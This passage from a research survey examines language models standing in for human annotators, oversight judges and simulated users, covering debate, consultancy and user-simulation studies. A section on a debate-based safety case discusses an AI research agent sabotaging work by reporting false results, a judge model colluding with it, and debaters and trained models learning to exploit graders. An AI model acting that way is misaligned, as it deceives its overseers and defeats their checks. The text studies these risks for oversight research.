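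They then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority labels. On average, it gave the reply it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed and an 80% chance when they were divided. Training on every individual label lowered both figures to about 66%, but the model's predictions still didn't distinguish divisive pairs from the rest. The reward model in the worked example at least learns the correct average for its labels, but with real prompts a model has only a few labels for each pair and can fail to learn the disagreement even when the labels contain it.

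### Asking a judge to represent a group

Giving an LLM judge a demographic profile is the simplest way to try to recover group differences. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this by having 23 open-weight models rate 7,210 texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. It compared each model's predicted distribution of ratings with the real distribution for the group named in the prompt.

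With no profile, the judges best matched White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models but only 5 of the 12 post-trained ones. Among post-trained models, profiles helped on average for White people, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree. Profiles worsened the match for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The result for graduate degrees suggests that models may simulate experts poorly, although a graduate degree is only a rough indicator of expertise.

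The table shows how far some groups' average ratings differ from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the matching profile changed the post-trained judges' ratings.

| Group and rating | Real difference | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White people, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black people, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
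| Asian people, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The judges exaggerated the first two differences, largely invented the third and reversed the fourth. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles shift ratings in a direction that often has little to do with the group. A profile improves the match when that shift happens to correct an error the judge was already making. For example, judges rated politeness too low, so almost any profile that raised the ratings helped.

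Annotators simulated one at a time can also be too alike. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2, a small and now obsolete model, to simulate the annotators of two datasets. In one dataset, three Muslim or immigrant annotators and three researchers with a Western background judged whether tweets about Brexit were hateful. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement among the simulated annotators was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on the model's sampling temperature.

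The other dataset came from eight experts in gender studies who labelled abusive messages to chatbots. At a high temperature, the simulated experts agreed with one another about as much as the real ones did (0.60 against 0.65). But only two of the eight personas resembled any real annotator, and one of them was the best match for seven of the eight experts.

### Filling in missing annotators

Developers who have some human labels may want a model to supply the labels that missing groups would have given. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) had four models predict individual annotators' ratings from their demographic profiles. They compared the models' typical error with the error from always predicting the dataset's average rating.

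| What people rated | Error of the average | Error of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI replies | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Toxicity of comments | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Offensiveness of comments | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness of emails | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| How doctors talk to patients | 0.87 | 0.99 |

On the last two tasks, all four models did worse than the average. Adding simulated annotators to the training data of a system that predicts ratings helped on safety and offensiveness, made little difference on politeness, and didn't help with doctors' communication. Xu and colleagues suggest that judging a doctor's manner depends on personal experience of healthcare, which a demographic profile does not contain.

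Where the extra labels did help, randomly chosen personas worked better than personas selected to represent different views. So the benefit may have come partly from having more labels rather than from representing the missing people well.

### Where synthetic preferences work

Simulated labels have a statistical advantage when human labels are scarce, because one person's yes or no is a very noisy estimate of what a group thinks. If a share p of the group would say yes, the average of k people's answers estimates p with a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/k. A model whose typical error is e is therefore about as accurate as the average of p(1 − p)/e² people's answers.

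*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 people from the group in question had rated each comment. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the answers of three to five women. Many preference datasets have no more labels than that for each pair, so using the model's estimate can be sensible. By the same formula, the estimate from the simulated experts in the worked example is about as accurate as the answers of three real experts.

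This advantage shrinks when a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, because the random errors of different people largely cancel out, while a bias that the simulator repeats on every pair remains. Amin and colleagues also found larger errors for smaller and more narrowly defined groups, which experts usually form. Human estimators did better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's ratings of each comment differed. Extra reasoning sometimes made the models' estimates worse, because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

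Synthetic preferences can also teach a skill that carries over to real people. *FSPO* (2025) trained a model on synthetic preferences to adapt its answers to a user after seeing a few of that user's choices, then tested it with 50 real people on 11 questions. The personalised answers won 68% of comparisons against the base model and 72% against a model fine-tuned on diverse viewpoints. Even if each person counts as only one observation, 68% is clearly better than chance.

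The information about real users' tastes in this test came from pairs of replies they had labelled themselves. The model learned how to use such information from synthetic data. This is a promising role for simulated people, because they only need to vary in enough ways for the model to learn the skill and do not have to match any particular group.

Simulation is also safer when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of experts and 93% of lay people prefer the same reply, merging the groups barely changes the label. Questions with a clear standard are often like this. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four LLM judges assessed legal answers on criteria such as whether the source documents supported them. Changing the judge left the preferred answer the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%. The labels therefore depend little on the choice of judge, but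 lawyers would still have to confirm that they are right, since all four models could share a mistake.

### Representing people or finding the better answer

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can apply the developer's own standards to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or, as representatives of the public, have a say in how the system should behave.

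Simulated annotators don't need to match real ones when the labels are meant to identify the better answer or to apply a developer's own guidelines. On a medical fact such as the risk to the kidneys, for example, the best annotator is whichever person or model is right most often. For both kinds of label, disagreement between annotators is mostly a sign of error, and a single consistent judge may work better than a varied panel.

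When labels are meant to represent a group of people, such as whether patients find the warning clear or frightening, simulated annotators need to answer as that group would. A majority vote discards the group's disagreement, which is part of the answer, and high agreement between simulated annotators is a reason for suspicion. Before using such labels, a developer needs real answers from the group, and even a small number can be enough to check and correct the simulation.

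In the third role, even a perfect prediction would not fully replace people's own judgment. On Coyne's account, a representative group's judgment carries weight partly because of who its members are, not only because it is evidence of something else. For example, a simulated patient may predict what patients would choose without giving them a say.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and collecting the labels for each one differently. For the ibuprofen replies, pharmacists or an accurate model could check the medical facts, while patients judge whether they understood the warning. With only a single label for the "better" reply, the reward model could not distinguish replies that lost because they were wrong from replies that lost because they were hard to read.

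## Can a model stand in for a human overseer?

A preference label is useful only if whoever gives it can tell which reply is better. Researchers who test scalable oversight need judges who cannot tell without help, and they often use a language model as the judge. A model that replaces a human supervisor should be accurate, but one used to predict how well people would supervise should perform as they would, mistakes included. The same result can therefore show that a model suits the first use and is unsuitable for the second.

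### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Many oversight experiments follow a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It places an AI between a non-expert, who supervises it, and an expert, who knows the right answers. For example, someone with no medical training might use an AI's help to decide whether X-rays show pneumonia, and a radiologist would then grade the answers. If the non-expert does nearly as well as the radiologist, the method of supervision looks promising for tasks where no human can check the AI.

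In *debate*, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, reasoning that it would favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater hears only one persuasive side.

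Researchers make two substitutions in this design. They replace the non-expert judge with a weaker model, or the human expert with a stronger one.

The early experiments made judges non-experts by hiding information from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the human judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people.

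In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters and tested human and model judges on the same kind of question. Without help, people scored 60% and models scored 48%, about chance for two options. Debate raised both scores by 28 points, to 88% and 76%. Consultancy raised people's accuracy by 18 points but the models' by only 6.

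Withholding the story makes a model a non-expert more reliably than telling it to act like one, for the same reason that a memory limit worked better than a persona prompt for simulated pupils. The stories are in the public domain and may have been in a model's training data, but a score of 48% suggests that this gave it no advantage.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks on which judges and debaters had the same information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate had no consistent advantage on these tasks over letting the judge answer directly, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

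### Human and model judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared people and models on 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technical developments, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People made 507 judgments in five experiments.

Each participant first stated their belief about the general topic, and the researchers kept the numbers with true and false beliefs roughly equal. The participant then chose between two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

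In the main debate experiment, the 92 judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its members could have improved just by guessing again. In two other experiments, people read a debate and answered before discussing it with anyone, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Pooling all three experiments gives a smaller but better-supported rise, from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 people, of whom 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it.

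The models judged the same debates without assigned beliefs. The table also shows how often each judge corrected a wrong answer or gave up a right one, calculated from the changes that Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 43% (13 of 30) | 1% (2 of 168) |
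| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 18% (5 of 28) | 10% (17 of 162) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% (8 of 27) | 6% (11 of 171) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% (10 of 16) | 6% (11 of 180) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% (6 of 14) | 0% (0 of 184) |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

### The models knew too much to begin with

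Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but has mixed effects on models. They acknowledge that this comparison is seriously confounded because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. If a judge is right 85% of the time before a debate, the debate can correct at most 15% of the judge's answers and could change any of the others from right to wrong.

The last two columns of the table allow a rough adjustment. If a judge starts with accuracy a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share b of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

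(1 − a)c − ab

For Claude Sonnet 4, this gives the observed fall of 6 points. If c and b stay the same but the starting point is the human 41.3%, it gives a rise of 6 points. The other models would gain between 15 points (GPT-4o) and 34 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro), compared with 16 for people.

These figures depend on only 14 to 30 wrong answers per model, and the statements a knowledgeable model gets wrong may be unusual. Even so, given these figures, the results don't establish that models respond worse to debate than people do.

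The evidence against small models is more convincing. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after the debates. Small models also strongly favoured whichever side spoke first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. A simulated overseer is supposed to have human failings, but a researcher would need to show that people have an order bias this large before counting it as a human failing.

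### Assigning false beliefs

Carro and colleagues told the models what to believe about each topic, to bring their starting accuracy closer to people's. They gave half of the judges a true general belief and the other half a false one. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%.

| Judge | True belief: right before and after | False belief: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
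| People | 61.7%, 70.2% | 20.0%, 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 94.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% |

The models' average scores now resembled the human ones, but their individual answers did not. Before the debate, people with true beliefs were 42 points more accurate than people with false ones, while the gap for the models was 70 to 93 points. People get many details right or wrong regardless of their general belief, but the models derived nearly every answer from the belief in the prompt. Models simulating members of the public also give answers that are too consistent with one another.

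The models were also wrong for a different reason than people were. A person who has never heard of exascale computers can learn about them from the debate, whereas a model assigned a false belief usually has the right information already and has been told not to use it. The prompt asked the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a changed answer may show only which instruction the model gave more weight. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further into the false belief, while people with false beliefs moved towards the truth.

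Assigned beliefs would also mislead a researcher deciding how to use judges' confidence. Human verdicts given with at least 75 points of confidence were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall, so discarding less confident verdicts improves accuracy. Models with false beliefs were usually more confident when they were wrong, so the same rule would discard their best answers.

Results for panels of judges have a similar problem. Carro and colleagues took majority votes among groups of three people who had read the same debate, and the votes were right 62.5% of the time. This is close to the 62.8% expected if people make mistakes independently, using the formula 3p² − 2p³ with the pooled human accuracy of p = 58.6%. Votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mostly matched the belief that the researchers had assigned to two of them, so they were right 95.5% of the time when that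 belief was true and 12.1% when it was false.

### Better judges, poorer simulations

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used richer personas. The study recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 fact-checked claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim with access to scientific sources, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it nearly unchanged, at 60.0%.

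GPT-4o then judged the claims in place of the participants, using a persona with each participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it, and 77.3% of the time when they didn't. The participants, whose debaters had no such information about them, were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o with no persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the participants.

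Simulated judges have an advantage for a developer who wants claims about COVID-19 checked. They made about a quarter fewer mistakes than people (22.7% against 29.9%), and a model can check thousands of claims a day.

These judges fail as simulations for the same reason. A developer who used them to estimate how many false claims get past human supervisors would underestimate the number.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same verdict as the person it replaced:

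| | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

Some of this agreement comes from both judges being right. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person who is right 70.1% of the time and a model that is right 77.3% of the time would agree on 61% of the claims. The observed 66.1% is about 5 points higher. For GPT-4o without a persona, the same calculation gives 58%, and the observed rate is 10 points higher. So in debates, the personas made the model more accurate but did not bring its verdicts closer to the people's.

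The personas did help in consultancies, where GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people hardly more often than chance. How much further agreement could improve depends on how often two people with the same beliefs would agree, which is probably well below 100%.

### Would a model judge pick the right method?

A researcher comparing debate with consultancy needs the difference in judge accuracy between them more than the accuracy under either one. A model could therefore still be useful if its accuracy was unlike that of human judges, as long as it got this difference right. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate judges were after a debate than after a consultancy.

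| Study | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 10 | – |
| Khan and colleagues | 10 | 22 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10 | 19 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Carro and colleagues | 9 | 2 (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Estimates of debate's advantage for human judges are very similar, though partly by chance. The estimate from Carro and colleagues has a standard error of about 8 points, and Michael and colleagues found no advantage when GPT-4 argued. All the model judges also favoured debate, but the advantage measured with them ranges from about a quarter of the human one to more than twice as large.

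Model judges could therefore help researchers discard methods that plainly don't work before paying for a human study. But a developer could not use them to determine whether debate improves human supervision enough to justify adopting it. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, but their greater knowledge makes them harder to use as stand-ins for non-experts unless researchers can withhold the relevant information.

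### A model in place of the expert

Some training methods rely on experts who can judge an AI's work but don't have time to judge all of it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how much models can improve with limited expert feedback. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human experts and gave each piece of work a written assessment and a score.

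A cheaper grader, based on the same model as the one in training, did most of the grading. Training against such a grader works at first, but eventually the model learns to please the grader in ways the expert dislikes. Ye and Benton therefore kept collecting new expert feedback during training and updated the grader with it. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

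where the scores come from the expert and the best score is the one reached when the expert grades everything.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback added to the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

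The written assessments mattered. In the story task, a grader fine-tuned on scores alone stopped being useful within 200 training steps of every update.

This design can show whether a cheap grader can learn the standards of a more capable one from a few examples, and which training methods make that easier. Testing this with people would have required tens of thousands of expert assessments, so using a model instead made the study feasible.

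Ye and Benton's design cannot show that human experts would prefer the resulting stories, because the same model supplied the feedback and the final scores. If Claude Opus 4.1 scores highly a kind of story that human editors find dull, a recovery of 100% means that the training has fully reproduced that bias. The design also can't show how many assessments human experts would need to give. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100. If human experts' scores varied three times as much, averaging out the noise would take nine times as many assessments. Experts may also disagree about what makes good work, as the three psychiatrists did about replies on mental health, which would leave the grader no single standard to learn. Ye and Benton call the model expert a simplification of real experts' preferences.

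### Simulated judges in a safety case

Developers could also use debate to train a model, by rewarding whichever side convinces the judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on this. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Debates over the agent's answers and actions continue after its release, as does its training. People could hardly judge so many debates, so the sketch uses a simulated judge, S, in place of human judgment, H.

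One of the sketch's main assumptions is "good human input", which has two parts. Human judgment must not be too far from the truth in any systematic way, and the simulation must not be too far from human judgment. For verdicts that are either right or wrong,

P(S is wrong) ≤ P(H is wrong) + P(S and H differ)

because S can be wrong only if H is wrong too or if the two disagree.

In the COVID-19 debates, this limit would be about 30% + 34% = 64%, although the simulated judges were wrong less than a quarter of the time. The limit is so loose because in many of their disagreements with people, the simulated judges were correcting human mistakes. Rahman and colleagues could identify these corrections because scientists had already checked the claims. On a question that nobody can check, a disagreement between S and H may be a correction or a new mistake, so the safety case depends on fidelity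 even though its purpose is accuracy.

Buhl and colleagues think the simulation is most likely to fail because the judge model deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such scheming. But the model judges in the experiments above differed from people without showing any sign of scheming, so a developer would also have to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones.

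In an online discussion of the sketch, Marie_DB, one of its authors, suggests that the judge could be much less capable than the agent, which might make the judge unable to scheme. But a less capable judge may also be less accurate, because debate did the most damage to the accuracy of a small model in experiments by Carro and colleagues.

In the same discussion, under a version of the sketch that UK AISI published as a forum post, a commenter whom another participant calls Wei objects that training may push simulated judges "out of distribution". The judges would then face kinds of cases on which no one has checked them. This could happen gradually or suddenly, and by accident or on purpose.

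Testing a simulated judge on ordinary arguments gives little protection against debaters exploiting its mistakes, because training searches for arguments that win. Suppose the judge departs from human judgment on only 1% of arguments, chosen at random. A debater that tries 100 different arguments has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that exploits such a mistake, and the reward for winning then makes that argument more common. This seems to have happened in a 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite. Training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment they cite, debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward than standard training on AI feedback did, so the problem may be manageable.

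Marie_DB replies that developers can keep the questions similar to those used in training and continue to retrain the system, including the simulated judges, while it is in use. But retraining can correct a judge only if people supply new verdicts on the new arguments; otherwise, the agent keeps adapting to the judge's mistakes.

Ye and Benton's experiments offer some support for the reply, since their graders stayed useful much longer when they kept learning from new assessments. Ye and Benton also found that a model's bad habits were hard to reverse once it had learned to exploit a grader, so the corrections have to come early. But their expert was a model that could assess any story they gave it. Wei's objection also applies to people, who may answer in a confused way or need a long time to think when they face a kind of question they have never considered. Retraining on hurried answers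 would teach the simulated judge to copy the confusion.

In another reply, a member of the institute's team describes work on debate methods that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those that people usually get right. They concede that the methods will not be competitive if too many important questions differ this much.

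## Do simulated users predict how real users fare in evaluations?

Language models also often play the users when developers test whether an assistant helps people. One model plays a user with a goal and some background facts, and another is the assistant under test. They exchange messages until the simulated user is satisfied or gives up, and then a program or an LLM judge scores the result. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service, the simulated user might want to return an order. The assistant can look up and change records in a shop's database, and a program checks whether the records are correct at the end.

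### How an over-informed user inflates a score

Suppose a developer tests a medical assistant on a case of sudden headache with a stiff neck, which needs emergency care. A real person might write "terrible headache, what can I take?" and mention the neck only if asked. An assistant that suggests a painkiller without asking questions would fail. But a simulated patient whose prompt contains the whole case may list every symptom in its first message, and the same assistant would pass. If the assistant still suggests a painkiller, the simulated patient may object that a stiff neck can be serious or ask whether it could be meningitis. The assistant's score then partly reflects the help it got from the simulated patient.

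In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had models replay 351 real sessions in which people asked AI agents to build apps, designs and other products. One real user, who wanted an aiming overlay for a computer game, complained that its colours weren't updating. When GPT-5.6 Terra simulated this user, it found a programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it. Users simulated by this model included code in their messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did.

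Designers sometimes give simulated users knowledge that real users may lack. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives its simulated mathematics user the correct answer and allows it to point out a wrong step, but not to reveal the answer. That suits the expert it is meant to play, but a student stuck on the problem could rarely do the same.

Other designers try to keep the simulated user from helping too much. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) limits its simulated user to minimal feedback because it tests whether an assistant can work out the user's preferences. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the simulated user answers direct questions from a short list of facts and declines all others. *MultiVerse* also cites an audit that found errors in 40–47% of conversations with τ-bench's simulated user. The rate was 16% in a new set of telecom tasks that constrained the user more tightly.

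### A trial of medical advice

A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues shows how much of a model's ability can be lost when real people use it. The trial gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten and assigned them to one of three language models or a control group. Participants had to identify the relevant conditions and decide what kind of care the case needed.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that language models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, people with the models chose the right care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying conditions. Bean and colleagues attributed the problem to incomplete exchange of information and people's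 difficulty using the models' suggestions.

A simple calculation shows what a simulated patient would have to get wrong. Let a be the share of people who tell the model enough, and u the share who adopt a correct suggestion. If nobody reaches the answer in any other way, the success rate is

0.949 × a × u

For the success rate to be 34.5% or less, a × u must be at most 0.36, which happens, for example, if 60% of people succeed at each step. If simulated patients always report every symptom and accept the model's answer, a and u both equal 1, and the predicted success rate would be 94.9%.

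The participants acted out written scenarios, so people with real symptoms may do better or worse. Testing with simulated patients can still catch some failures before release. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients, with personas based on real conversations, to test medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. It warns that real conversations are longer and more varied, and that developers still have to monitor a chatbot after release.

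Experts do not necessarily benefit from using a model either. *Exploring patient trust* cites a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. A simulated physician who made full use of the model's suggestions would therefore overstate how much the model helps real physicians.

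### Real and simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people, each of whom played the customer in one of 165 tasks. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Of the 31 simulators, most of the general-purpose models led to a higher completion rate than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate people led to lower rates, but the researchers think this was because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

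The simulated customers made the work easier by giving more details at the start and complaining less. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like the real customers made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

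τ-bench's scores also have a problem that better simulation would not solve. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successful. Even a perfect simulated customer would therefore leave the developer with a score that often differs from customers' own verdicts.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users underestimated an assistant's success with real people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, then selected three tasks at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. Simulated success on the selected tasks therefore averaged 50%, close to the 45.2% with American participants, but the gaps were larger at some levels. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the assistant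 succeeded with participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks where three of the five simulated runs (60%) had succeeded, it succeeded with participants only 39.0% of the time.

Chance accounts for some of this, because a task can fail five times without being impossible. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected success rate of 1/7, or 14%, and a task with three successes would have one of 4/7, or 57%. So chance may explain nearly half of the error on the hardest tasks but very little on the moderate ones.

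The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The standard simulated customer, which represents neither group in particular, had an average error of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers.

Simulated conversations also seemed to fail for different reasons than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and judged the user mainly responsible in 62% of the human conversations but 40% of the simulated ones. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's execution, but real customers more often needed it to handle misunderstandings and incomplete requests.

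### First clicks on an interface

Interface designers use an even simpler test that involves no conversation. In a *first-click test*, people see a picture of a web page or app and click where they would start a task, such as activating a membership. If many click in the wrong place, the designer may move or rename a button.

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, used simulated participants to repeat 12 such studies from companies and other organisations. The original studies included 3,431 people and 45 tasks. The distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from that of real clicks in 53% of tasks. Some of the other 47% may also differ, since a test can miss a real difference when there are few participants. A newer model, step-by-step reasoning, more random sampling and different kinds of persona did not make the clicks meaningfully more realistic, although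 they could make the answers more believable.

The researchers work for UXtweak, whose platform runs tests with real people, so they may have a commercial interest in this result. They also tested only OpenAI models. But the finding suggests that simulated users differ from real ones in more than their verbose, cooperative conversation.

### KnowSim: tracking what the user knows

When people use an assistant to learn something, their knowledge changes during the conversation. A persona prompt such as "you are a novice" doesn't specify how it should change, and models also tend to lose an assigned persona over time. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested reminders in 28-turn conversations with simulated students who had ADHD. Repeating the whole persona reduced the drift by 35–38%, and instructions targeting the specific behaviour that had drifted reduced it by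 87%, but none of the reminders eliminated it.

*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps an explicit record of what the user knows. A model first breaks a topic into concepts and marks which ones a person must understand before others. For example, a patient asking whether a slow-growing lymphoma has become aggressive would need to know what lymphoma is before making sense of the scan results. The simulated user's grasp of each concept is rated as unaware (0), struggling (1), partial understanding (2) or knows well (3). Novices start with low ratings and advanced users with high ones.

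After each exchange, a model labels how well the assistant explained every concept, and fixed rules update the record:

- A good explanation raises a concept by one step. A brief mention can only move it from unaware to struggling.
- The user cannot get far with a concept while its prerequisites are weak.
- Too many unfamiliar concepts at once overload the user and slow all progress, though partial progress carries over to the next turn.
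- The user never forgets a concept during the conversation.

The model that writes the user's next message sees this record. It may not bring up a concept of which the user is unaware, and it should make realistic mistakes about concepts with which the user is struggling. *Knowledge gain* is the total progress over the conversation:

KG = Σ max(0, final value − starting value)

If a novice moves from 0 to 2 on two concepts and from 0 to 1 on a third, the gain is 5.

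Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with people in 705 conversations about competition mathematics (MathQA) or specialist questions from many professions (ExpertQA). Each person used three assistants, which differed either in the underlying model or in how they explained things. For each pair of assistants where people's results clearly differed, the researchers checked whether the simulator favoured the same assistant, which guessing would get right half the time. They compared overload, interaction quality and how well the explanations suited the user in both subjects, and knowledge gain in mathematics only.

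| Simulator favoured the same assistant as people | MathQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 13 of 13 | 10 of 12 |
| Intermediate and advanced users | 14 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| All users | 27 of 37 (73%) | 26 of 35 (74%) |

The results for novices are very good, but they are less certain than they look from the counts, because several comparisons came from the same conversations. It is also unclear how much the knowledge record contributes. On interaction quality, the only measure that simulators without such a record could produce, KnowSim agreed with people in 77% of 22 comparisons. The best simulator without one, which had a user profile and a fixed description of starting knowledge, agreed in 73%, which is one comparison fewer.

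Lee and colleagues suggest that advanced users were harder to predict because they care about more than learning. A novice mostly wants to understand, which is what the record tracks. An expert may want a quick answer and be bored by an explanation of the basics, and the simulator does not model boredom or frustration. Advanced users also have little left to learn. When the researchers tested nine current assistants, simulated novices gained 11.8 to 15.5 points, while simulated advanced users gained 0.3 to 0.7, so there was hardly any difference among the advanced users' gains to rank the assistants by.

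The "advanced" users in the human study were crowdworkers who did well on a ten-question test, so the results may not hold for professionals. This matters for the finding that the best assistant depends on the user. Among the nine assistants, DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, sixth on that measure, had the best average rank for advanced users. The finding is plausible but less certain for advanced users, because the simulator's results matched human results less often for them than for novices.

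### Inflated scores and wrong winners

A simulated user who makes every assistant look equally good can still show which one is best. Let h₁ and h₂ be two assistants' scores with real users, b the error that the simulation adds to both, and e₁ and e₂ the errors specific to each. The difference between their simulated scores is

(h₁ + b + e₁) − (h₂ + b + e₂) = (h₁ − h₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The shared error b cancels out. The wrong assistant wins if the specific errors favour it by more than its real disadvantage.

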